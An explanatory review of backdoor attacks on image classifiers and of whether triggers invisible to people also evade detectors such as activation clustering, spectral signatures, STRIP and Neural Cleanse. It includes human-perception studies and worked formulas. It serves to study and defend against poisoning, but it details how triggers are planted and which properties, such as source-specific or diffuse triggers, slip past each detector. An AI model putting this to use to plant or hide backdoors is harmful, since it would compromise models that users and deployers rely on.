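# Does a backdoor trigger that people cannot see also escape automated detectors?

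## What a backdoor is, and who or what might notice it

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour an attacker places in a machine-learning model. When the input contains a trigger, a pattern or property the attacker has chosen, the model gives the output the attacker wants. On other inputs it works normally. Most backdoor research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The first attacks date from 2017, and the best known of them used marks that anyone could see. Many later triggers are changes too slight for people to notice.

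Being invisible to people does not by itself hide a trigger from software built to find backdoors. A trigger works only if the network responds to it, and software can look for that response instead of the mark. Detectors catch some invisible triggers and miss some visible ones. Much depends on what the detector can examine and on other properties of the trigger, such as whether it acts on every kind of image.

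A common view is that triggers people cannot see are also harder for detectors to find. According to *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019), once triggers are invisible "the task of detection becomes substantially more difficult". *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes imperceptible triggers as a way to keep both humans and detectors from telling clean data from altered data. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), Guo, Tondi and Barni reason that an attacker needs altered training images to be indistinguishable from clean ones, so the trigger must be as imperceptible as possible. Their conclusion concerns only human sight, although their premise also applies to inspection by software.

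The 2019 paper also contains a good reason to doubt that a trigger hidden from people is hidden from detectors. According to the paper, a trigger can be hidden from people because neural networks pick up differences that people are bad at perceiving. A detector that reads the network's internal computations has access to those same differences.

### A traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave what became the standard example. Its classifier sorts photographs of US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The researchers took clean training data, which consists of photographs with correct labels, and added altered photographs of stop signs. Each altered photograph showed a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on the sign and was labelled as a speed-limit sign. The yellow square is the trigger. "Speed-limit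 sign" is the target class, the label that the backdoored classifier gives to inputs that contain the trigger.

The finished network classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. This percentage is the attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that the network assigns to the target class. On clean photographs, the network's average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. A customer who tests the network on ordinary photographs would accept it, because none of them has a yellow square. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

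The poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker has altered, can be small. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They used a visible patch as the trigger and poisoning rates of 5% (2,500 images) and 0.3% (150 images). The attack success rate was 100% at both rates, and accuracy on clean images stayed within 0.2 percentage points of a clean model's.

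The altered images are much more concentrated than these rates suggest, because all of them carry the label of the target class. That class has only about 5,000 clean images, so the altered images make up roughly a third of it at a poisoning rate of 5% and about 3% at a rate of 0.3%. This makes them more exposed to software that checks the training data one class at a time.

Attack success rate matters for detection too, because some attempted backdoors fail, and a detector that passes a model with a failed backdoor has missed very little. For example, Tajalli and colleagues tested an invisible trigger that slightly coarsens the colours, and its attack success rate was 1% on one dataset at the lower poisoning rate.

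### Four places to notice it

A person can look for signs of a backdoor in the images. Software can look for them in the training data, in inputs while the model is in use, or in the finished model.

| Who or what looks | Has access to | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A person looking at images | Training images with their labels, or inputs in use | Any view of the network's internal computations |
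| Software checking the training data | Every training image and label, and often a network trained on them | Knowledge of which images carry a trigger, if any do |
| Software checking inputs in use | Each input as it arrives, and the model's output for it | The training data, and time |
| Software inspecting the finished model | The weights, or only the answers to queries; often some clean images | The training data, and any example of the trigger |

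Which of these are possible depends on who trains the model. A company that trains its own classifier on pictures collected from the internet can use all four. If it pays someone else to train the model, or downloads a finished one, it has no access to the training data and can only watch the inputs and examine the model. Guo and colleagues also separate defenders who can read a model's weights and internal values from those who see only its inputs and outputs. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the defences act after training, when any backdoor is already in place.

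Each of the three kinds of software check has a typical method. Activation clustering searches the training data for classes whose activations, the values that the network's units compute, fall into two groups. Input filtering checks each input for signs of a trigger while the model is in use, so it must be fast. In a car, for example, it must finish before the car reaches the junction. Trigger reverse-engineering looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign all inputs to one class. An unusually small change suggests that the model has a backdoor.

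All of these detectors miss some backdoors and raise some false alarms. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs or models that a detector wrongly flags. A detection score means little without this rate, because a detector could catch every trigger by flagging every input.

Someone who reads the labels may still notice an attack whose trigger is invisible. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Learning Backdoors* that an inspector can easily spot a mismatch between an image and its label. A stop sign labelled "speed limit", for example, looks wrong with or without a yellow square on it. Some attacks leave the labels correct for this reason.

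Software can check for a backdoor in places that people cannot see. A network's feature space consists of the representations it computes from its inputs, and its parameter space consists of its weights and channels. A backdoor may leave a measurable difference, or footprint, in the input, the features or the parameters. The features of a stop sign with the trigger must differ at some point from those of the same sign without it, or the network would give both the same label. Gu and colleagues found such a difference in their traffic-sign networks, where a few groups of neurons in a late layer were active only when the trigger was present.

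The difference is harder to find for a defender who doesn't know the trigger. Only one of the footprint measures that Tajalli and colleagues used can be computed from the model's weights alone. The others need clean data and either the trigger or the altered training images. So even when a backdoor leaves a large footprint, a defender still needs a method that can find it without knowing the trigger.

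### What "imperceptible" means

An imperceptible trigger is one that people do not notice. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) distinguish two cases. A change may be invisible even beside the original picture, or the altered picture may look normal only when seen by itself. Showing the original can make a large difference. Their participants flagged a photo-app colour filter in 98.6% of side-by-side comparisons, but in 33% to 39% of cases without the original. Sunglasses, which researchers have used as a trigger for face recognition, count as a visible trigger even though people generally don't find them odd.

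Only a test with people can settle whether they notice a trigger. Liu and colleagues knew of very few attack papers that included one, or that even put a number on how closely the altered images resembled the originals. A common score for that resemblance is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares an altered image with its original pixel by pixel. The first step is the mean squared error (MSE): take the difference at every pixel, square it, and average the squares. For images whose pixel values run from 0 to 255,

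PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE),

in decibels (dB). A higher value means a smaller change, and for two identical images the value is infinite.

Brightening every pixel of a 32 by 32 grey image by 10 steps gives an MSE of 10² = 100 and a PSNR of 10 × log₁₀(65,025 / 100), or about 28.1 dB. Changing only a 4 by 4 square of the original image, by 80 steps per pixel, gives squared differences that add up to 16 × 6,400 = 102,400. Dividing by the image's 1,024 pixels gives the same MSE of 100, and therefore the same PSNR, though the first image is slightly brighter all over and the second has a conspicuous square in it.

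PSNR can also give similar scores to real triggers that differ in visibility. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of somewhat larger photographs, Tajalli and colleagues measured 26.53 dB for a visible patch and 26.58 dB for a warp, a slight bending of the whole image that people find hard to see. On CIFAR-10 the scores were further apart, at 25.8 dB for the patch and 31.5 dB for the warp, so PSNR sometimes does separate the two. Zhang and Isola (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, found that PSNR and SSIM, another popular score, miss many nuances of human perception.

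PSNR is a rougher stand-in for human detection when people have less to compare an image with. Liu and colleagues compared PSNR with human detection rates for 20 attacks, half of them backdoors. If detection always fell as PSNR rose, the rank correlation would be −1. It was −0.82 when participants saw the original next to the altered image, −0.59 when they saw other clean images from the same collection, and −0.48 when they saw no clean images. Someone checking inputs to a model in use has no original to compare, so PSNR is a poor guide to what they would notice.

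### Implication, tendency and necessity

One invisible trigger that a detector catches is enough to refute the claim that software will miss every trigger people cannot see. For the counterexample to be fair, people must really fail to notice the trigger, the backdoor must work, and the detector must catch it at a tolerable false positive rate. The answer also depends on the detector. A trigger that gets past an input filter but can be detected in the training data has not escaped all automated detection, although it has escaped a defender who runs only the filter.

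Finding out whether invisibility makes a trigger more likely to evade detectors requires comparing many triggers, ideally ones that differ only in visibility. Such comparisons are hard to arrange because invisible triggers tend to differ from visible ones in other ways too. A warp, for example, changes more pixels than a patch does, but changes each one less. If a detector finds the patch and misses the warp, the reason may be how widely the change is spread rather than whether people can see it.

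Tajalli and colleagues provide indirect evidence from measurements of the footprints of ten attacks, in 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate. On average, triggers that changed the image less did not leave smaller footprints inside the network. The rank correlation between input and feature footprints was −0.11 (95% interval −0.41 to 0.24), and between input and parameter footprints it was −0.24 (−0.41 to 0.07). Both correlations are negative, contrary to the common view that these footprints rise and fall together. But both intervals include zero, so the data do not establish that smaller changes to the image go with larger footprints inside the network.

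The colour-coarsening trigger is the clearest case. It had the smallest input footprint of the ten, with a PSNR above 40 dB on all four datasets. But on a scale from 0 for the smallest footprint to 1 for the largest, it averaged 0.67 in feature space and 0.70 in parameter space. These measurements relied on knowledge of the attack, so tests of actual detectors are needed to show whether a defender can exploit them.

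Visible triggers that detectors miss refute a third possible claim, that a trigger must be invisible to get past detectors. Two properties make such triggers plausible, and neither depends on whether people can see the trigger.

Triggers differ in which classes they work on. A universal trigger works on inputs from any class, while a source-specific trigger works only on inputs from certain classes. If the yellow square turns stop signs into speed-limit signs but leaves warning signs alone, it is source-specific. Basic trigger reverse-engineering looks for a change that sends all inputs to one class, which a source-specific trigger does not do. Li and colleagues, who call this a "partial backdoor", report that it can evade detectors that assume a universal trigger.

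The other property is whether the pattern stays the same from one input to the next. If it changes, the trigger is sample-specific. *DeBackdoor* (2025) puts the warp in this group, since bending two different pictures changes different pixels, and notes that such triggers get past methods that expect a single trigger on all inputs. The warp is a borderline case, because the bending is the same for every image. A detector that looks for a repeated pixel pattern will not find one, but the network may still respond to every warped image in much the same way, and a detector that measures the response could detect the similarity.

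The US standards institute NIST (2025) observes that most defences were built for image classifiers with fixed trigger patterns. Most evaluations of defences in the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed used simple, visible patches. A high score on such patches does not establish how well a detector would do against a trigger that nobody can see.

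## 2018 to 2019: the first detectors and what each one measures

Four detectors from 2018 and 2019 are still standard test cases. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), for example, ran all four. Activation clustering and spectral signatures search the training data, STRIP filters inputs while a model is in use, and Neural Cleanse inspects a finished model. The original papers tested them mostly on visible triggers, so the early scores alone are weak evidence about invisible ones. It is more informative to look at what each detector computes, because a trigger can escape only if that quantity looks normal.

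### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, assumed a defender who has the whole training set but cannot trust any of it. A backdoored network labels a real speed-limit sign correctly because it detects the features of a speed-limit sign. It gives the same label to a stop sign with a yellow square, the trigger, because it detects the stop sign and the trigger together. They therefore expected the activations of the last hidden layer to differ between the two cases.

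The defender trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training image through it, and records the last hidden layer's activations as a list of numbers. The lists are long, and distances between very long lists are a poor guide to which images are alike. The defender therefore compresses each list to ten numbers with a standard statistical method, independent component analysis. Then, for each class separately, an algorithm called k-means divides the images into two groups, G₁ and G₂. It looks for the division that minimises

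Σ_{i in G₁} ‖aᵢ − μ₁‖² + Σ_{i in G₂} ‖aᵢ − μ₂‖²,

where aᵢ is the compressed list for image i, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of the two groups.

K-means splits every class into two groups, including classes with no altered images. The defender therefore needs a rule for deciding whether a split indicates altered images, and Chen and colleagues tried three.

The rule that takes the least computation compares the sizes of the groups. More than 99% of the time, altered images fell into a different group from clean ones, so a class with 15% altered images split 85 to 15. Most clean classes split more evenly, but two of the ten split 70 to 30. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which combines two of the early detectors to check medical images, flags the smaller group if it makes up at most 35% of the class. That cut-off would have raised false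 alarms on both of those clean classes.

Another rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups describe the data. The definition in scikit-learn's *silhouette_score*, a function in a widely used software library, takes two distances for each image. The first, a, is its average distance to the other members of its own group, and b is its average distance to the members of the other group. The image's score is

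s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score of the class is the average over its images. If a is 2 and b is 10, s is 0.8, and the image clearly belongs where it is. If b is only 2.2, s is about 0.09, and the division is close to arbitrary.

Chen and colleagues suggested flagging a class when its score exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. An image with a score of 0.15 is only about 18% farther from the other group than from its own. Their ten test classes scored 0.09 to 0.33 with altered images and 0.07 to 0.11 without. A threshold of 0.12 would have caught eight of the ten and raised no false alarms. A class of warning signs scored 0.09 in both conditions, so no threshold could have distinguished them.

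The most reliable rule also required the most computation. The defender removes one group, trains a new network on the remaining data, and uses it to classify the removed images. Let l be the number of these images that receive their training-set label, and p the number that receive the most common other label. The new network should give most images in a clean group their training-set label, but it should recognize most stop signs that were labelled as speed-limit signs as stop signs. The group is suspect if l/p is below 1. In the same ten classes, the ratio was at most 0.13 for altered groups and at least 3.54 for clean ones.

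People could see all the triggers in these tests. They were a small pattern of inverted pixels in the corner of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits; a Post-it-like mark on stop signs; and the made-up word "travelerthehorse" at the end of film reviews. The clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of the MNIST images into altered and clean when 10% of each digit class was altered. It made no mistakes on the traffic signs or the reviews.

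Chen and colleagues also clustered the digit images by their raw pixels, without a network. Accuracy fell to 58.6%, much worse than the 90% they would have got by flagging nothing. Although the trigger was plainly visible, clustering detected it only from the network's responses to the images, not from the pixels alone.

Part of that response came from the wrong labels. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and added altered 4s, 5s and 6s to it. The altered images had activations close to those of ordinary 4s, 5s and 6s. The network had learned to tell those digits from the merged class but never had to tell a 7 from an 8, so the natural variety of the class did not confuse the clustering, which was 99.9% accurate. This source of separation requires the altered images to have wrong labels, but it does not depend on whether people can see the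 trigger.

### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) also train a network on the suspect data and examine one class at a time. Their detector scores each image by how far it lies from the class average in one particular direction.

Write R(xᵢ) for the features of image i, taken from one of the network's later layers, and R̄ for the average features of its class. The algorithm subtracts R̄ from the features of every image and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix. It then computes the matrix's top right singular vector v, the direction of length 1 along which the features of the class vary most. The score of image i is

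τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².

Even a small number of altered images can determine this direction. Suppose they make up a share ε of the class and their average features differ from the clean average by a vector Δ. This difference adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ, or 0.0475‖Δ‖² when ε = 5%. If Δ is long enough, the added variance exceeds the natural variation within the class, v moves closer to the direction of Δ, and the altered images get the highest scores.

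Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which this works. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of each population in any direction. If

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some cut-off along v puts less than a share ε of the clean images, and less than a share ε of the altered ones, on the wrong side. When altered images make up 10% of the class, the gap between the averages must be about 7.7σ. At 5% it must be about 11σ, and at 1% about 24.5σ. The authors made no effort to find the best constant, and the detector can succeed when the condition fails. The trend matters more than the exact figures: the fewer the altered images, the farther from the clean ones they must lie for the guarantee to hold.

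The defender first guesses an upper limit on the number of altered images in a class. The algorithm removes 1.5 times that number of images from every class, starting with the highest scores, and trains a new network on the rest. It does not determine whether there was a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 250 means discarding 375 images from each of the ten classes. If only 250 images carry a trigger, at least 3,500 of the discarded images are clean, a false positive rate of 7%. Discarding them did little harm in the tests, where accuracy on clean images was about 92% to 93% before and after retraining.

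The triggers were a single pixel, an X or an L, in various colours and positions. Two of the examples are nearly imperceptible. A grey pixel in the sky around a plane could pass for cloud, and a brown pixel on a car could pass for dirt. Tran and colleagues describe them as "not easy to detect with the human eye", but did not test this with people.

They ran 18 attacks at two strengths. With 500 altered images in the target class, one round of removal left at most seven of them in the data. With 250, the detector missed at most one altered image in the 12 attacks with success rates above 95%, and between 1 and 57 in the six with success rates below 90%. It missed 57 in the attack with the weakest backdoor, which had a success rate of 74.2%. Retraining still cut that rate to 2%, compared with 1.2% for a network that had never had a backdoor.

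In these tests, the detector did best on the triggers that the network had learned best. The authors expected this, because a trigger predicts the label so reliably that training tends to amplify it in the features. In the two single-pixel examples, 250 altered images were too few for the network to learn the trigger to the authors' standard of roughly 90% success, but 500 were enough. If subtle triggers generally need more altered images, an attacker who uses them to stay invisible is more exposed to this kind of detector, though two examples are too few to establish that.

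Tran and colleagues applied the same calculation directly to the raw pixels and found the signal too weak to detect. Raw pixels were not enough in the digit experiment either.

Both training-data detectors depend on latent separability, the assumption that triggered and clean inputs form separate groups in feature space. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, call the two detectors the "canonical baselines" of this approach, and later feature-based detectors refined it. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee the separation, because the network only has to give altered and clean images the same label, whether their features are far apart or close together. Qi and colleagues report that the groups can be harder to tell apart at low poisoning rates, in line with the inequality above, and that the separation varies between datasets.

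### STRIP

Someone who downloads a finished model has no training data to search. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents an input filter for this situation. The filter needs a small set of clean images and the probabilities the model assigns to each class, but not the model's internal values.

The filter exploits the strength of a universal trigger. If a yellow square makes the model answer "speed-limit sign" whatever else is in the picture, the answer should stay the same even when the rest of the picture is heavily altered. STRIP makes N copies of each incoming image and blends each copy with a different clean image. In the paper's example, a clean handwritten 8 blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 produced different predictions, but when the 8 had a small square in the corner, the model classified every blend as a 7, the target class.

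To turn this into a number, STRIP computes the entropy of the model's prediction for each blend and averages the results:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ,

where yₙᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to class i for blend n. With ten classes, a prediction that treats all of them as equally likely has an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. An even split between two classes gives 1 bit, and complete certainty gives 0. STRIP flags an input when H is below a threshold.

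The formula differs slightly from the example because it measures how unsure the model is about each blend, without comparing the blends. A clean image whose blends all produced confident but different answers would score near 0, like an image with a trigger. In practice, blending usually made the model less sure of clean images. Their average H was about 1 bit on CIFAR-10 and 0.53 on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. It was only about 0.2 on the handwritten digits, which leaves a smaller gap between clean and triggered inputs.

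The defender can set the threshold without seeing a trigger. The defender computes H for clean images, fits a normal distribution to the values, and places the threshold so that the share of clean images below it matches the chosen false positive rate. In one of the digit tests, H for clean images had a mean of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074, and the threshold for a 1% false positive rate was 0.026.

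Gao and colleagues tested five combinations of trigger and dataset, using 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each. At a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP missed 1.85% of the digits with a nine-pixel square. It missed none of the digits with a heart-shaped trigger as large as the image, and none of the triggered images in the other two datasets. Raising the false positive rate to 3% reduced the share of digits missed with the square to 0.75%.

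Gao and colleagues also varied how visible a trigger was. They trained backdoored models with one of their CIFAR-10 triggers at five levels of transparency, from 50% to 90%. They considered the most transparent version "almost imperceptible", and it still had an attack success rate of 99.93%. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, STRIP missed 0.10% of the images with that version and none at the other four levels. The experiment changed the trigger's visibility while keeping its pattern the same, but it covers only one trigger and one dataset, and it relies on the authors' own judgement that people would hardly notice the faintest version.

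In the case tested, the trigger's size made no difference to STRIP, which had no misses and no false alarms with a Hello Kitty cartoon spread over the whole image at 70% transparency. However, Qi and colleagues write that the assumption behind STRIP does not hold for many attacks whose triggers are not confined to one part of the image.

STRIP performed worst on source-specific triggers, which work only on images from certain classes. Gao and colleagues trained a model in which the trigger worked on seven of the ten classes. Its success rate was 98.2% on those classes and below 20% on ships and trucks. The entropy of triggered images still differed from that of clean ones, but a defender would need examples of the trigger to use the difference. They concluded that STRIP is not effective against this kind of trigger. The failure is consistent with STRIP's design, because a trigger that depends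 on an image's content may stop working when that image is blended with another.

STRIP is fast enough to use in a running system. Ten blends were enough on the traffic signs, and checking an image added about 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 that classification took.

### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) looks for a backdoor before the model receives any triggered input. The defender needs the finished model, some clean images with correct labels, and enough computing power to run a long search.

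The method treats a backdoor as a shortcut. Making a clean network classify every picture as a speed-limit sign requires changing a large part of each picture, but a small square is enough in a network with the yellow-square backdoor. Neural Cleanse therefore applies trigger reverse-engineering to each class in turn and checks whether one class needs an unusually small change.

A change consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives every pixel a number from 0 to 1. The changed image is

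x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

Where the mask is 0, the pixel stays as it was. Where it is 1, the pattern replaces it completely, and values in between mix the two. For a candidate target class t, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over the clean images. Here f(x′) is the model's prediction and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from t. The term |m| is the sum of all the mask values, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Without this term, the search could simply paint over the whole picture. The program adjusts λ as it goes so that more than 99% of the clean images still end up in class t.

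The size |m| measures how much of the picture the change replaces, which is different from how noticeable the change is. A solid 4 by 4 square has a mask of size 16. Gao and colleagues' cartoon overlay is 70% transparent and covers a whole 32 by 32 image, so its mask has a value of 0.3 at each of 1,024 pixels, for a size of about 307. The faint overlay is far larger than the conspicuous square by this measure, although the search might find a smaller change with the same effect.

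Once every class has a mask size, the detector looks for an outlier. It takes the median of the sizes, and then the median of their distances from that median, which statisticians call the median absolute deviation (MAD). The anomaly index of a class is

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator an estimate of the standard deviation when the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class when its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

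Suppose a model has ten classes. The nine clean classes need masks of size 60, 70, 80 and so on up to 140, and the target class needs a mask of size 20. The median size is 95. The distances from the median, from smallest to largest, are 5, 5, 15, 15, 25, 25, 35, 35, 45 and 75, so the MAD is 25 and the denominator is 1.4826 × 25, or about 37.07. The target class has an index of (95 − 20) / 37.07, or about 2.02, so the detector flags it.

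If the target class needs a mask of size 30 instead, the median and the MAD stay the same, and the index is 65 / 37.07, or about 1.75. The detector misses the backdoor, even though the mask is half the size of the smallest clean one. The clean classes vary so much in this example that even a mask of size 0 would give an index of only 2.56. Whether Neural Cleanse finds a trigger therefore depends on the other classes as well as on the trigger.

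Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. In four of them (one classifier of digits, one of traffic signs and two of faces), the trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered about 1% of the image. The other two were face-recognition models from an earlier attack paper, one with a square trigger and one with a watermark, each covering 7% of the image. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and the six matching clean models were below 2. The detector also flagged some classes that were not the target, 23 in a model that recognises 1,283 people and one in a model with a 7% trigger.

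The change the search recovers need not match the attacker's trigger. For the white squares, it appeared in the right place and looked roughly similar. For the two larger triggers, it appeared elsewhere in the image and was much smaller, with a mask of size 311 for a square of 3,481 pixels. Neural Cleanse looks for any small change that activates the backdoor, so it could expose a model whose real trigger is invisible, provided the network also responds to some compact patch.

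Wang and colleagues also found that the method fails when the trigger is too large. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, the anomaly index fell below the threshold once the white square grew beyond 14 by 14, about a fifth of the picture. The limit was about 18% of the image for the digits and 39% for one of the face models. They note that larger triggers are generally easier for people to see, so in these tests the detector missed the most visible squares.

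Outlier detection also fails when many classes have their own backdoors, because small masks are then no longer unusual. On the traffic signs, it failed when more than eight of the 43 classes had backdoors. The search still recovered the right triggers, and a person looking at them could have noticed the problem.

For source-specific triggers, Wang and colleagues proposed searching every pair of source and target classes separately. This worked on a digit classifier whose trigger affected a single pair, but it multiplies the number of searches by roughly the number of classes. The basic search already took 5.2 hours on the model that recognizes 1,283 people, although stopping unpromising searches early cut that to 1.3 hours.

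### What each detector assumes about the trigger

Guo and colleagues observe that a defence usually works well only under a specific threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker and the defender can do. The four detectors make different assumptions about the trigger:

- **Activation clustering** assumes that the altered images form a group of their own within the target class, and that this group is smaller than the clean one.
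- **Spectral signatures** assumes that the average features of the altered images lie far from the clean average, relative to the natural spread of the class and the number of altered images.
- **STRIP** assumes that the trigger still decides the label after blending, whatever the other picture shows.
- **Neural Cleanse** assumes that one small change to the pixels sends images from every class to the target class, and that most classes have no such shortcut.

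None of the four detectors depends on a person being able to see the trigger. From 2020 onwards, researchers showed that some conspicuous triggers violate the assumptions behind these detectors.

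## From 2018: triggers people cannot see, and how they first fared against detectors

Researchers first hid triggers so that people would not notice them. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, trace the idea to a 2017 attack whose creators wanted altered images to look the same as clean ones to human inspectors. By 2018 another group was using changes meant to be too slight to notice. According to *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, a visible trigger is risky for an attacker because an administrator who sees an odd mark on an input may suspect a backdoor, audit the model, and stop using the company that supplied it.

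Attackers soon aimed to fool software as well as people. Guo and colleagues write that after 2017 researchers tried to make triggers imperceptible and to alter fewer training images. Both changes were meant to get altered data past defences that check inputs or training data, and many of those defences are programs.

### Why a faint trigger might be harder for software

The best argument that invisibility also hinders software is that some early detectors were designed for small or visible triggers. Guo and colleagues list the assumptions behind the defences they review. Of six methods that check inputs, three are designed for a trigger that occupies one region or a small number of pixels. One of these, SentiNet, uses a saliency map to find the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. It cuts out the suspicious region, pastes it onto clean images, and checks whether the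 network's labels for them change. The method needs a small trigger with recognizable edges, and a faint pattern spread over the whole image has none. For one of the methods that examine a finished model, the stated assumption is a "visible trigger signal".

Detectors like these could easily miss an invisible trigger, but most of their assumptions concern the trigger's size and position rather than its visibility. A single altered pixel is small and local, but people may not notice it. People can easily see a cartoon blended over the whole picture, which has no particular location. Only the need for edges and the "visible trigger signal" come close to requiring a trigger that people could see.

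A trigger that barely changes an image might also barely change its features, so altered images would lie close to clean ones in feature space. Guo and colleagues describe two studies that fit this idea. In one, the k-means step of activation clustering did poorly at separating clean images from images with a single altered pixel. In the other, a faint noise pattern was harder for both activation clustering and spectral signatures to detect.

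The single-pixel study also weakens the argument, because a revised detector caught the trigger. The new detector replaced k-means with a statistical model that chooses the number of groups itself, and then blurred the images in each group. Blurring removes a single odd pixel, so the network again gave the altered images their true labels. The detector caught 96.2% to 98.9% of the altered images, with a false positive rate of 0.2% to 0.4%. Spectral signatures had also removed nearly all images with a single-pixel trigger once the network had learned the trigger well. K-means failed to separate the altered images, but the trigger still left a difference that other methods could use.

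### What people noticed

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, tested whether people really miss their own trigger, the warp. They took 25 photographs of German traffic signs, made a warped copy of each, and mixed the 50 images together. Forty people learned how the attack works and what its images look like, then judged whether each image was genuine. Nguyen and Tran repeated the test with four older triggers.

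Participants gave the wrong answer for 28.0% of the images in the warp test, compared with 2.6% to 7.7% for the older triggers. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so they did notice the warp fairly often. They flagged 61.4% of the warped images and 17.4% of the genuine ones as warped. The visible signs of warping included a round sign that was no longer quite round and a sign with a slightly curved edge.

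Liu and colleagues tested the same warp on people without such training. They collected 1,526 questionnaires, each with 20 images or image pairs, from computer science students at three institutions. To match their two definitions of stealth, some students compared each altered image with its original, while others judged whether an image looked normal by itself, with or without a few clean examples to refer to.

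| Setting | Warped images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained participants, warped and clean signs mixed (2021) | 61.4% | 17.4% |
| Students, original alongside (2022) | 28.5% | 5.2% |
| Students, three other clean images for reference (2022) | 17.8% | 12.5% |
| Students, no clean images (2022) | 32.6% | 23.7% |

The second column needs to be read alongside the third. Students with no clean images flagged more warped images than students with the original alongside, but mainly because they were more suspicious of all images. Students flagged warped images more often than clean ones by 23 percentage points with the original alongside, 5 points with other clean images, and 9 points with none. An untrained person without the original can therefore barely see the warp, while someone who knows what to look for can see it much more easily. The two studies used different images,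 so training may not account for the whole difference.

Other supposedly faint triggers were easier to notice. Between 70% and 80% of the students noticed backdoors that add weak noise to the whole image, including one from a paper that called its trigger "human imperceptible". Visible patches had average detection rates of 89% to 93%. Liu and colleagues also tried to recruit participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but gave up. Workers there called pairs of images different about half the time, whether they were identical or had nothing in common.

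The strongest evidence of invisibility comes from a February 2026 study of a newer trigger. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues showed 20 people sets of five images and asked them to pick out the one that carried the trigger. They used 200 sets from each of three datasets and told the participants beforehand what triggers typically look like. The participants chose the wrong image 80.22% of the time, and guessing would give 80%. Everyone had to choose one image from each set, so a participant's general suspicion could not affect the score, unlike in the two earlier studies.

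### The same faint noise, with a different scope

*Invisible Backdoor Attacks*, first released in 2019 and revised in 2020, tested four invisible triggers against Neural Cleanse. One uses steganography to hide a line of text in the image. The other three are noise patterns, one limited in the overall size of the change, one in the number of altered pixels, and one in the largest change to any pixel.

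The researchers chose steganography partly because programs can detect how it disturbs the natural distribution of an image's bits. They estimated visibility from similarity scores, without testing it on people. One score, PASS, lines up two images and compares their structure, giving 1 for identical images. On traffic signs, the hidden text scored 0.9997 and the noise with a small overall size scored 0.9911. The noise with a limit on the largest change scored only 0.8904, slightly worse than the 0.8920 of a visible trigger from an earlier attack, though it did slightly better than that trigger on a second score, LPIPS. It is doubtful that this pattern was invisible on traffic signs. The noise with a small overall size is more likely to have been invisible, especially in the detector tests, which used a version only a tenth as large as the one that scored 0.9911.

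All the detector tests used German traffic signs and the same type of network. The table lists the classes that Neural Cleanse flagged as targets.

| Trigger | Universal trigger, true target 28 | Source-specific trigger, true target 7 | A separate trigger for every class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible 4 by 4 square | 28, 12, 2 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hidden text | Not tested | 0, 1, 2 | None |
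| Noise, small overall size | 28 | 0, 1, 2 | None |
| Noise, few altered pixels | 28, 0 | 0, 1 | None |
| Noise, small largest change | 28, 11 | 0, 1, 2 | None |

Neural Cleanse found the true target class of every universal trigger, including the faint noise with a small overall size, which had an attack success rate of 91.9%. The result was cleanest for this noise, where the detector flagged only the true target, class 28. For the visible square, it also flagged two wrong classes. Each trigger was tested on only one model, so the difference in false alarms may be due to chance.

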